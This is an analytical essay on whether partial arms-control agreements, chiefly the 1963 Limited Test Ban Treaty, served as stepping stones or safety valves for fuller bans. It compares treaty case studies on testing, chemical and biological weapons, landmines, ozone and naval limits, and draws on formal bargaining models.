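The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, each with one warhead. From 1970 it replaced 550 of them with Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each, so the same 1,000 launchers could deliver 2,100 warheads (450 + 3 × 550). The Soviet Union began deploying multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) in the mid-1970s. Its largest missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten warheads, so 308 launchers could deliver about 3,000.

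### Did MIRVs need underground tests?

After 1963, American laboratories used underground tests to develop new warheads for Minuteman III and for the Poseidon submarine missile, which entered service soon after it. Warheads that share a missile have to be small and light. The difficult part is the primary, the fission bomb that sets off the main stage of a hydrogen bomb, and laboratories can test it at a low yield. Norris and Cochran point out that 453 of the 715 Soviet tests were below 20 kilotons, which suggests that many were tests of primaries. The treaty barely hindered this kind of work.

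A comprehensive test ban in 1963 might have delayed MIRVs without preventing them. The Polaris A-3 submarine missile, which entered service in 1964, already carried three fairly light warheads of about 200 kilotons each, but it could not aim them at separate targets. The United States could perhaps have put such warheads on a manoeuvring stage, which could be developed without nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union was behind in small warheads in 1963 and would probably have found this harder. The claim that a total ban would have prevented multiple warheads therefore looks too strong for the United States but more plausible for the Soviet Union.

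### How the race might have run without the treaty

The growth in warheads does not by itself refute Kennedy's claim. The American stockpile grew from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to 28,000 in 1963 and then levelled off within a few years. The timing alone does not show that the test ban caused this levelling-off, since the treaty placed no limit on production and the armed forces were by then close to having the weapons they wanted.

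The best evidence that the treaty constrained weapons development concerns particular kinds of weapon. The Soviet Union could not legally test another 50-megaton bomb, because the explosion would have been far too large to contain underground. It also had to stop nuclear tests in space. Norris and Cochran think that five Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962, four of them in space, were probably part of its work on missile defence. After 1963 neither superpower could explode a defensive warhead at high altitude to see how it behaved. This may have made missile defences less reliable and so easier to give up in 1972, but the SALT record contains other reasons for that decision. Underground testing was also a partial way round the ban. In 1971 the United States tested the warhead for its Spartan interceptor missile under Amchitka Island in Alaska, in its largest underground explosion.

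A better approach would compare the weapons laboratories' plans from before the summer of 1963 with what they did afterwards. If they carried out 40 tests a year after planning 60, the treaty probably slowed them, but if they had planned only 30, the safeguards may have sped them up. Yearly totals can't settle this because they record only what happened with the treaty in place.

### How many countries got the bomb

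At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he saw a possibility that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Four countries had them then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974. Most analysts believe that Israel also had weapons by the end of the 1960s, although it has never confirmed this, and South Africa built its first device in 1979. The total at the end of the 1970s was about eight, roughly half the lowest number Kennedy mentioned.

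South Africa later dismantled its weapons, while Pakistan and North Korea built their own. Fedchenko lists eight countries that had tested by 2016, and adding Israel would bring the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

This is the most encouraging of the counts, but it is hard to say how much the 1963 treaty contributed. Kennedy was warning of a possibility, not making a forecast, so the shortfall does not measure what any treaty prevented. The NPT, American security guarantees to allies and the cost of a weapons programme are all likelier explanations. A country can also build a simple fission bomb without testing it, as South Africa did.

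India had joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and its 1974 test complied with the ban on atmospheric explosions because it was underground. Pakistan and North Korea also carried out their first tests underground. The treaty may have discouraged some governments from starting a weapons programme, but the exemption for underground tests that the three original parties had kept for themselves was open to every other party too.

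## What other partial treaties led to

What followed other partial agreements varied widely. Governments signed a full ban on landmines nineteen months after a weak protocol in 1996, but they took twenty-two years to get from a cap on underground nuclear tests to a comprehensive test ban. Agreements on biological weapons, the ozone layer and battleships are three more cases.

### The 150-kiloton cap

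By 1974 the Soviet Union was again calling for a comprehensive test ban. The United States resisted because it doubted that it could verify a ban or keep its warheads reliable without tests. That March, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko agreed to ban underground tests above a yield they had yet to choose. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that it flew to Moscow for "technical discussions" and finished a treaty in five weeks. American officials wanted a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, with the State Department preferring a lower figure and the Pentagon a higher one. Nixon and Brezhnev settled on 150 and signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974.

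The treaty still allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons, but it imposed a real limit. Between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests above that limit, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons, and the United States carried out about a dozen. *TTBT*, a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists website, considers the cap militarily important because neither side could go on testing the high-yield warheads that mattered for a first strike. However, very large tests had already become awkward for the United States because they shook buildings in Las Vegas.

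In Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974, reproduced by FAS), the parties also promised to keep their tests to a minimum and to continue negotiating towards an end to all of them, but they set no date for this. The treaty ran for renewable five-year terms, and consultations before the end of each term were optional. After the cap took effect in 1976, the Soviet Union tested more often than before.

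*Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the test ban, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes two diplomats who thought the cap did harm. John Edmonds, who led the British delegation in the next round of talks, called its contribution "negative". Alva Myrdal called it a "disgraceful conspiracy between the two superpowers" that strangled attempts to reach a total ban. Ifft recalls that the treaty had hardly any supporters in the United States. People who wanted to keep testing feared it would lead to a comprehensive ban, and advocates of arms control feared it would delay one. Ifft thinks both groups were partly right.

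### What the cap did for verification

The best argument that the cap was a stepping stone is that it got the two militaries used to checking each other. In the companion 1976 treaty on civilian explosions, the Soviet Union accepted foreign observers on its soil under an arms control agreement for the first time, according to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whom Johnson cites, called these treaties a "dry run" in which the superpowers made a political commitment and then worked out how to verify compliance.

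Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites, which each side needed to convert seismic signals into yields, but only after ratification. The treaty went unratified for sixteen years, and the two governments observed its limit on explosive yield without the data. American officials and newspaper columnists accused the Soviet Union of cheating, partly because American seismologists did not allow enough for the hard rock at the main Soviet site. Ifft reports that British seismologists, who calculated lower yields, were closer to the truth.

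In 1988 each side let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The visitors lowered a cable down a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave them the yield. The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with new rules for such measurements and for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union monitored two American tests under these rules, but the United States never monitored a Soviet one, because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing.

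The cable method was of little direct use for a comprehensive ban, because it measures explosions that the host has announced and inspectors of a total ban have to find hidden ones. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, addressed that problem more directly by arranging with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries. Over fourteen months the scientists showed that nearby stations could detect even a one-kiloton explosion muffled in a cavity, the trick that had worried Eisenhower's advisers. Johnson credits this work with weakening the old argument that nobody could verify a ban, after which the American weapons laboratories relied more on the claim that they had to test to keep their warheads safe and reliable.

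### Small steps as a reason to wait

In the 1970s and 1980s, officials also used a smaller limit to hold off a larger one. Jimmy Carter opened talks on a comprehensive test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977, and they went well for a year. The Soviet negotiators moved towards the Western position on verification and offered to suspend civilian explosions. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Energy pressed for a lower threshold instead of a ban, though they did not oppose a ban outright. Carter tried to win them over by shortening the proposed ban to five years and then to three, and by allowing tests of up to 100 pounds of explosive yield, but these concessions satisfied nobody. The talks lapsed after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, and his administration formally withdrew in 1982.

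When Mikhail Gorbachev pressed for a comprehensive test ban in 1986, Reagan replied that the two sides should first fix the verification of the 1974 cap and then negotiate a "step-by-step program" that would ultimately end testing. Gorbachev agreed. The resulting talks allowed both countries to keep testing in the meantime, and American officials said they expected testing to continue well into the next century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An Amended Nuclear Pact Holds Hope of Total Ban*. At the 1990 NPT review conference, the United States wanted the final document to give priority to "step-by-step negotiations" between the superpowers. Mexico refused, and the conference ended without one.

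This comes close to the safety-valve reading, but the partial treaty did not cause American opposition to a ban. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, wanted to continue testing and had other arguments for it. The cap gave them something to offer in place of a ban. Without it they would probably have refused a ban more bluntly, and it is hard to say whether that would have brought one sooner.

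### The 1991 amendment conference

States without nuclear weapons had one way to apply pressure themselves, because one third of the parties to the Limited Test Ban Treaty could demand a conference to amend it. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of national legislators, noticed this clause in 1984 and took the idea to Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat and Nobel laureate. On 5 August 1988, the treaty's 25th anniversary, a small group of states including Mexico and Indonesia proposed an amendment that would also ban underground tests. They needed 39 parties to back a conference and had 41 by May 1989.

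The conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991. The United Nations background paper *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995) records that 100 of the 117 parties attended. Nobody put the amendment to a vote because the United States and Britain could veto it. Instead, the parties voted 74 to 2, with the United States and Britain against and 19 abstentions, to let the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, continue consultations and resume the conference at a suitable time.

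The British government said it objected only to the venue. In the House of Lords that June, the minister, Lord Caithness, said a test ban belonged at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the standing forum for arms talks. Lord Kennet replied that the vote had been about whether to pursue a ban, not where to negotiate it (Hansard, 1991). Caithness answered that this was "absolutely right" and that he was not sure he saw the point of the question. Another peer suggested that the government really wanted to test warheads for its new Trident missiles. Johnson confirms that Britain had at least three more such tests planned.

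Aaron Tovish, who had worked on the campaign, argues in UNIDIR's *CTBT Passing the Test* (2006) that the amendment effort "contributed decisively" to ending American and British tests. He points out that during the conference, members of Congress proposed to cut off money for testing, and that in August 1993 the Clinton administration agreed to multilateral talks on the same morning that Alatas had called the treaty's parties together. The amendment effort did create pressure, but "decisively" is too strong. The bill that eventually passed was a response to a later Soviet moratorium, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). The conference also got little press coverage because the Gulf War was about to begin.

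Even so, this is one of the few cases in which a clause of the 1963 treaty helped the search for a comprehensive ban. The three original parties could veto the conference's result but could not stop it from meeting, so for two years Alatas could threaten to reconvene it and leave the United States and Britain isolated again.

### How testing stopped

The comprehensive ban came mainly from a series of national moratoria. In February 1989 two underground tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov used a television appearance to call for a march, and tens of thousands of people joined him. The Soviet Union then cancelled 11 of the 18 tests it had planned for that year. The main Soviet test site closed in August 1991. Gorbachev announced a moratorium that October, and France announced one the following April, after its Green Party won almost 15 per cent of the vote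 in regional elections.

The US Congress then attached a nine-month testing moratorium to a spending bill and required the government to seek a comprehensive ban by September 1996. Bush called the testing provision "highly objectionable" but signed the bill in October 1992. Britain had to stop as well, because it tested in Nevada. The five recognised nuclear powers carried out 18 tests in 1990 but only one in 1993. By the time governments began negotiating the comprehensive ban in January 1994, most of the five had already stopped testing.

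The 1963 treaty had removed fallout, the most visible harm from testing, but when radioactive leaks made it visible again in Kazakhstan, a mass movement formed within weeks. This supports one part of the safety-valve reading, that hiding the harm reduces pressure to end testing. But the movement also drew on Kazakh nationalism, and it succeeded partly because Moscow was losing control of its republics. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the reason for developing new warheads.

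The NPT's extension in 1995 produced a deadline for the test ban. NPT parties had held review conferences every five years, but Johnson finds that complaints there about testing had little effect for two decades. The NPT was due to expire in 1995 unless the parties extended it, and the nuclear powers badly wanted an indefinite extension. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reported the other parties' concern that the nuclear powers would lose interest in the test ban once they had the extension. The other parties agreed to the extension on 11 May 1995, together with a call to finish the test ban by 1996. China carried out a test four days later, and in June France announced eight more, according to a chronology by the Congressional Research Service (2003).

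### The comprehensive ban that is not in force

India blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size anywhere. It can enter into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names nine that have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999.

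The treaty has nevertheless had considerable effect. So far 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, most recently Tonga in the summer of 2026. Countries have conducted fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past thirty years, compared with more than 2,000 before that. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that a network of over 300 monitoring stations is operating provisionally and detected all six North Korean tests.

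The missing ratifications matter most for inspections. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020, which China denies. The seismic data are inconclusive, and the treaty's organisation can't send inspectors until the treaty is in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an on-site inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

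The Limited Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, entered into force about two months after its signing. Its parties had left out underground tests, which they could not agree to ban. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear test explosions, but any of 44 listed countries can keep it from entering into force by not ratifying it.

### Biological weapons first, chemical weapons later

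The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. In 1968 Britain proposed to deal separately with biological weapons, which would be easier to give up because armies thought them unreliable. The Soviet Union and its allies objected that a separate treaty could intensify the chemical arms race. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

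The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It does not cover chemical weapons, but in Article IX the parties promised to keep negotiating in good faith for an early agreement on them. They also planned to review progress on chemical weapons at a conference five years after the convention entered into force. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

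The "early agreement" took almost 21 years. Iraq used chemical weapons heavily against Iran in the 1980s. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted short-notice inspections, which earlier Soviet leaders had always refused. In March 1988 Iraq killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja, and photographs of the dead appeared around the world. After the Gulf War of 1991, in which American troops had to prepare for Iraqi gas attacks, Bush gave up his demand to keep a small chemical stockpile until other countries had joined. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It requires parties to declare their weapons and destroy them under inspection, and it lets any party request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

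There is little sign that the 1972 convention did much to bring about the chemical treaty. Article IX kept chemical weapons on the agenda in Geneva, but the agreement came from a war and a change of leadership in Moscow. The convention may have helped mainly as a warning. While it was in force, the Soviet Union built an enormous secret biological weapons programme, and in 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Negotiators who suspected this had good reason to want inspections in the chemical treaty.

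The ban on biological weapons never gained verification rules like those for chemical weapons. The parties began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. So biological weapons, which governments banned first, ended up with the weaker treaty. This is some evidence for the safety-valve reading, although a ban on biological weapons is also much harder to verify, since a small laboratory can make them with equipment that has ordinary uses.

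### A disappointing landmine protocol

The weakness of the partial agreement on landmines seems to have brought the stronger one sooner. Anti-personnel mines were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after the wars had ended. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition founded by six organisations in 1992, wanted a total ban. Governments instead revised an existing UN protocol on mines by consensus, which gave every military power a veto.

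The revised protocol, adopted on 3 May 1996, required that metal detectors be able to find anti-personnel mines and that mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves. Mines laid by other means did not have to self-destruct if they were inside marked and guarded areas, and states could take up to nine years to meet some of the requirements. The campaign and the International Committee of the Red Cross called the protocol inadequate, as did a number of governments that had already decided to give up anti-personnel mines.

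In October 1996, Canada invited governments that supported a ban on antipersonnel mines to Ottawa. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return within fourteen months to sign one. They negotiated the treaty outside UN forums, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. In Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a longer transition. The others refused, and the United States stayed out. In December, 122 countries signed the ban.

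The partial agreement left the harm visible and the campaign intact. A somewhat better protocol might have split the coalition by satisfying its more cautious members. The drawback of this quick success was that Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. Because anti-personnel mines are a minor weapon, 122 countries could give them up without waiting for their rivals. Even so, in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

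### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The ban acted as a small safety valve. Consumers had mostly associated the problem with spray cans, so public interest declined afterward while other uses of CFCs kept growing.

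Governments could not agree on international limits on CFCs, so in the Vienna Convention of March 1985 they promised only to cooperate on research and exchange information. But they also passed a resolution that set up talks on a protocol with controls, which they aimed to finish by 1987. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Du Pont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell substitutes.

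The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in September 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to have experts review the science at least every four years. Unusually, if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on substances the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. The parties decided in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for rich countries. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

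The ozone treaties are the clearest example of a partial agreement that led to deeper limits, even though the first treaty contained none. A resolution with a deadline ensured that delegates were already negotiating when the alarming news from Antarctica arrived. But limiting CFCs was easier than arms control because a few companies made most of them, substitutes were within reach, and a country that cheated did not endanger its neighbours' survival.

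### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 they limited their total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years. They also limited aircraft carriers.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left the number of cruisers open, partly because France refused to accept limits on submarines and Britain wanted cruisers to protect its trade. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Navies soon treated these limits as the standard and began building "treaty cruisers" to match. The competition moved to what the treaty still allowed, as nuclear testing moved underground after the 1963 test ban. A conference in Geneva failed to stop the cruiser competition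 in 1927 because the British and American delegations could not agree on how many cruisers each country needed.

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 set limits on cruisers. The Washington treaty had provided for another conference after eight years, the economy was in trouble, and Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, the new leaders of the United States and Britain, both wanted to save money. The treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. France and Italy did not accept the new limits.

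The deeper agreement lasted less than seven years. Many Japanese naval officers considered the lower ratio an insult and a danger, and the extension to cruisers made them angrier. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi in November 1930, and Hamaguchi died the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement. The main limits expired at the end of that year.

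The Washington treaty led to a deeper one, the London Naval Treaty of 1930, but the London treaty helped the opponents of both. Neither the stepping-stone nor the safety-valve reading predicts this outcome. Japan's army was also taking control of foreign policy after its conquest of Manchuria in 1931, so the naval limits might have collapsed even without the London treaty.

### The five cases side by side

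The table counts the years from each partial agreement to the next major one on what it had left out.

| Partial agreement | Promise to keep negotiating | Scheduled review | Verification built | Visible harm removed | Organised supporters left | Years to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Yes, no date | Optional talks every five years | Little before 1988 | Mostly gone since 1963 | Few until the 1980s | 22 |
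| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes, no date | Conference after five years | None | No, but chemical weapons drew little notice until the 1980s | Few | 21 |
| Landmine protocol, 1996 | No promise of a ban | Yearly meetings | None | No | Many | 1.6 |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Yes, with a target of 1987 | Regular conferences | Research and data exchange | No, and new damage appeared | Scientists, environmental groups and some governments | 2.5 |
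| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Only to meet again | Conference after eight years | None beyond reports on new ships | Partly | Yes in Britain and the United States, few in Japan | 8 |

A promise to keep negotiating made little difference unless it came with a date. The two slowest cases both had a solemn promise and no deadline. In the ozone case, governments set a target year, started the talks and met the target. The NPT's 1995 expiry date served as a similar deadline for the test ban. Ordinary review conferences had much less effect, since a government could attend one without changing anything.

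Quick deepening of a partial treaty was most consistently associated with harm that people could still see and a group still organised around it. Both were present for landmines and ozone. Both were weak for nuclear tests and chemical weapons during the long years without progress. Agreement came after leaks in Kazakhstan and gas attacks in Iraq had made the harm visible again. The naval case fits less well, because cost did more than public alarm to bring about the 1930 treaty.

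The cases show no simple pattern on verification. The landmine ban, the fastest case, had none, but it could work without military rivals trusting each other. The chemical treaty and the test ban, by contrast, both had to wait until governments would accept inspections. Verification seems to have been necessary for deeper limits between rivals, but it was clearly not sufficient.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty resembles the slow cases on the same columns. It had an undated promise, no scheduled review and no verification system. It also removed most of the visible harm, and its supporters dispersed. The next limit on tests came eleven years later, and the comprehensive ban came after thirty-three.

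### What five cases cannot show

These five cases are famous because something followed, so looking only at them makes partial agreements seem more fruitful than they are. A fair sample would also include agreements with no sequel. In the Seabed Treaty of 1971, for example, governments banned nuclear weapons from the ocean floor and promised to keep negotiating a wider ban on arms there, but they never agreed on one.

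Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of six features from each other or from those of outside events. The chemical treaty and the test ban came within four years of each other, just after the Cold War ended, so a single cause may explain both. The fast cases also dealt with easier problems. Campaigners may have kept working on landmines and CFCs because success looked possible, in which case the organised support was partly a result of the problems being easier to solve.

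Larger statistical studies answer somewhat different questions. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) coded the design of 234 randomly chosen agreements, which shows how governments build treaties but not whether the treaties later deepen. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of whether treaties work and found that enforcement was the only design choice with the potential to make them more effective. That result concerns compliance and outcomes under an existing treaty. To test whether partial agreements act as stepping stones or safety valves, researchers would need a list of such agreements, including those that led to no further limits, with the date of any later limit on what each had left out.

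## What formal models say about partial agreements

Because there are so few historical cases to compare, economists and political scientists have also studied partial agreements with formal models. These models start with assumptions about what each side wants and can do, and are used to work out what each would choose. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions, but they show what would have to be true for a partial deal to help or block a deeper one. Most of the models below concern trade, the environment, international organisations or bargaining in general, so they apply to nuclear testing only by analogy.

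### An illustrative example

In an example with invented numbers, a full ban on testing passes if public pressure for it is greater than political resistance to it, including from generals, weapons laboratories and senators. Public pressure is 10, of which 7 comes from visible fallout. A partial deal ends the fallout and reduces the pressure to 3.

| Political cost of a full ban | Without a partial deal | After a partial deal |
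|---|---|---|
| 8 | Passes (10 against 8) | Fails (3 against 8) |
| 8, but the partial deal cuts it to 2 | Passes (10 against 8) | Passes (3 against 2) |
| 12 | Fails (10 against 12) | Fails (3 against 12) |
| 12, but the partial deal cuts it to 2 | Fails (10 against 12) | Passes (3 against 2) |

In the first row, the public loses a full ban that it would have won without the partial deal. In the second, the partial deal builds trust and monitoring, which cut the cost by 6. The full ban therefore still passes, but it would have passed without the partial deal too. In the third row, a full ban was never available, so the partial deal is a gain because it ends the fallout and gives up nothing. The partial deal is a true stepping stone only in the last row, where it has to cut the cost by more than 9.

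Let P be the pressure for a full ban, C the cost of the ban, V the pressure that a partial deal removes and D the amount by which the deal lowers the cost. A full ban passes without a partial deal if P > C, and after one if P − V > C − D. A partial deal can therefore block a full ban only if V is greater than D, and can make one possible only if D is greater than V. The difference required depends on the gap between P and C. With pressure of 10 and a cost of 8, the partial deal blocks the ban if V exceeds D by 2 or more. With a cost of 12, it makes the ban possible only if D exceeds V by more than 2.

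The result also depends on the year. A cost of 12 fits the summer of 1963 better than a cost of 8, since a comprehensive ban was probably out of reach then. Suppose better seismometers would have lowered the cost to 8 by the late 1960s, with or without a treaty. If the superpowers had still been testing in the atmosphere, pressure of 10 would then have been enough for a comprehensive ban, whereas the pressure of 3 left after a partial deal would not. A partial deal can therefore prevent a full ban a few years later, even if no full ban was possible when governments signed it. But waiting would have exposed the public to several more years of fallout, and the pressure might have faded for other reasons.

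### How a partial deal changes the alternative

People judge a full agreement against what they would have without it, and a partial deal can improve that alternative. Levy (1997), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, used this idea to show how a bilateral trade deal can undermine support for multilateral free trade.

In Levy's model, countries differ only in how much capital and labour they have, and each country decides by majority vote, so the result depends on the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion. Trade offers this voter a wider choice of goods, but it also changes wages and the return on capital, which may leave the voter worse off. A deal with a similar country brings much of the extra choice while changing wages and returns very little.

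Suppose, again only for illustration, that the median voter's welfare is 10 with no deal, 14 with the two-country deal and 12 with the wider one. The wider deal passes if it is voted on first, because 12 is more than 10, but it fails if the two-country deal is already in force, because 12 is less than 14.

Levy also found that a two-country deal can never increase support for the wider one. Suppose the status quo is worth 10 to the median voter and the wider deal only 8, so the voter rejects the wider deal. The same voter will accept a two-country deal only if it is worth more than 10, which makes the wider deal even less attractive by comparison.

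This is close to the safety-valve reading, with less fallout as the early gain for voters. Levy's blocking result requires the partial deal to give "disproportionately large gains to key agents", and parents who worried about strontium in milk arguably got such a gain in 1963. But a more modest partial deal, worth 11 to the median voter, would leave the wider one worth having. Levy's claim that partial deals never help holds only if the value of the wider deal stays the same. People who see the test ban as a stepping stone reject that assumption, because they think experience with a first treaty makes a second one safer and so more valuable.

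Liu, in a comment also called *A political-economic analysis of free-trade agreements*, found a problem with the production function Levy used for one type of goods and reworked the model with a different function. The voting argument above does not depend on the original function, but the claim about which countries' deals are most likely to do harm might depend on it.

Governments have their own reasons to care what happens if no wider deal follows. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2011) models how governments behave when they expect to negotiate a binding treaty later. Two regions choose their environmental policies in the first period and negotiate over emissions only in the second, when one can also pay the other. A lax policy in the first period makes cutting emissions more expensive in the second.

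Each region's payoff from the later agreement is what it would get if the talks failed, plus a share of the joint gain from agreeing:

payoff = F(own) + α × [J − F(own) − F(other)]

Here F is a region's fallback, meaning its welfare if the talks fail, J is the two regions' combined welfare under an agreement, and α is the region's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. A region can therefore gain by damaging the other's fallback. Suppose α = ½ and a lax policy lowers a region's own fallback by 1, the other's by 4 and J by 2. The surplus from an agreement, which is J minus both fallbacks, then rises by 3. The region loses 1 from its fallback but gains half of the added surplus, so it ends up 0.5 better off, while the other region ends up 2.5 worse off.

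Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship, and it tempts strong bargainers most. A weak bargainer expects to get little more than its fallback, so it prepares for a world without an agreement, in which it would pollute more and get less use out of clean technology. If each extra tonne of pollution does more harm than the last, a region can also push the other into cutting back by committing itself to pollute heavily.

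In this model, delay always leads to more pollution after the eventual agreement than an immediate binding treaty would have. Under special conditions, it can lead to more pollution than if the regions had never negotiated. In the paper's example of investment in clean equipment, the prospect of talks doesn't change how much regions invest early, so the eventual agreement still reduces pollution. In an example where governments sell permits for future emissions in advance, the bad incentives exactly cancel the agreement's benefit.

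Beccherle and Tirole give several reasons why governments might delay, including the lack of an agreed way to measure emissions, and they apply the same logic to loopholes in an early deal. A partial arms agreement is similar because the parties expect to negotiate again and can meanwhile use whatever it does not restrict to strengthen their bargaining position. The Soviet Union did not accept Johnson's proposed missile freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, but began talks in 1969, when it had nearly caught up. This fits the model, but the Soviet Union also had military reasons to build missiles, so it does not prove that bargaining was the motive.

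The paper recommends that if an ambitious climate treaty is impossible, countries should at least limit the permits they hand out for future use. The nuclear equivalent would be a pause in the activity that a partial agreement still allows. The Soviet Union asked for one in 1960, when it accepted a ban on underground tests above a certain size on condition that smaller tests also stopped for a time. The 1963 treaty included no such pause.

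### Why leaders settle for less

One explanation for why governments sign so many weak agreements, even if strong ones are better, is that weak ones can help politicians win elections. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2020) call a treaty weak if a later government may or may not comply with it.

In a simple case from the 2016 version of Battaglini and Harstad's paper, a government negotiates a treaty to cut pollution, with a sanction for breaking it. The winner of the next election complies if that costs less than the sanction. The "green" party sees complying as less costly than the median voter does, and the "brown" party sees it as more costly.

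Suppose these costs are 4 for the green party, 6 for the median voter and 8 for the brown party. A sanction above 8 makes both parties comply, and one below 4 makes neither comply, so either way the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one party. With a sanction between 4 and 8, only the green party would comply, so voters have a reason to choose between them. A green government can set the sanction at about 8. The median voter would rather comply at a cost of 6 than face that sanction, and so leans green. A brown government can set it at about 4, so that the median voter would rather face the sanction than comply.

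Battaglini and Harstad find that if politicians value office enough, governments of both kinds will always sign a weak treaty, even when a strong treaty, or no treaty, would be better for the two countries together. These governments also promise deeper cuts than they would if they did not have to face voters, because they know the next government may not deliver all of them.

One of their examples is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. American negotiators had planned to return emissions to 1990 levels, but Vice-President Al Gore pushed them towards a 7 per cent cut that the Senate was unlikely to accept. George W. Bush defeated Gore in 2000 and dropped the plan to ratify. The case fits the model, but the evidence about Gore's motives comes partly from anonymous interviews with negotiators, and he may simply have wanted a stronger treaty.

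A partial treaty need not be weak in this sense. The superpowers kept the ban on atmospheric tests whoever was in office. The model better fits the treaty's promise to seek a comprehensive ban, since a willing government could act on it and an unwilling one could ignore it with few consequences. Voters and campaigners who mistook the promise for a commitment would then have overestimated what they had won.

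Leaders may also settle for less because large concessions are dangerous to the side that makes them. In *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) study talks that either side can leave at any time. They assume that a concession by one side improves what the other would get by walking out, and that walking out is wasteful compared with agreeing. They show that these two conditions alone force the sides to concede gradually.

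For example, suppose two sides are dividing 100 and each demands 80. Either can go to arbitration, which splits the difference between their demands and then deducts 5 from each side's share. At the start, arbitration would leave each side with 45, while both expect to agree on 50 if they keep talking. If the first side lowers its demand by 20, the second can get 55 through arbitration, so it does better by leaving the talks. If the first side lowers its demand by only 4, arbitration would give the second 47, so it keeps talking. In this example, any single concession larger than 10 would give the other side a reason to leave, and that limit would be higher if arbitration deducted more.

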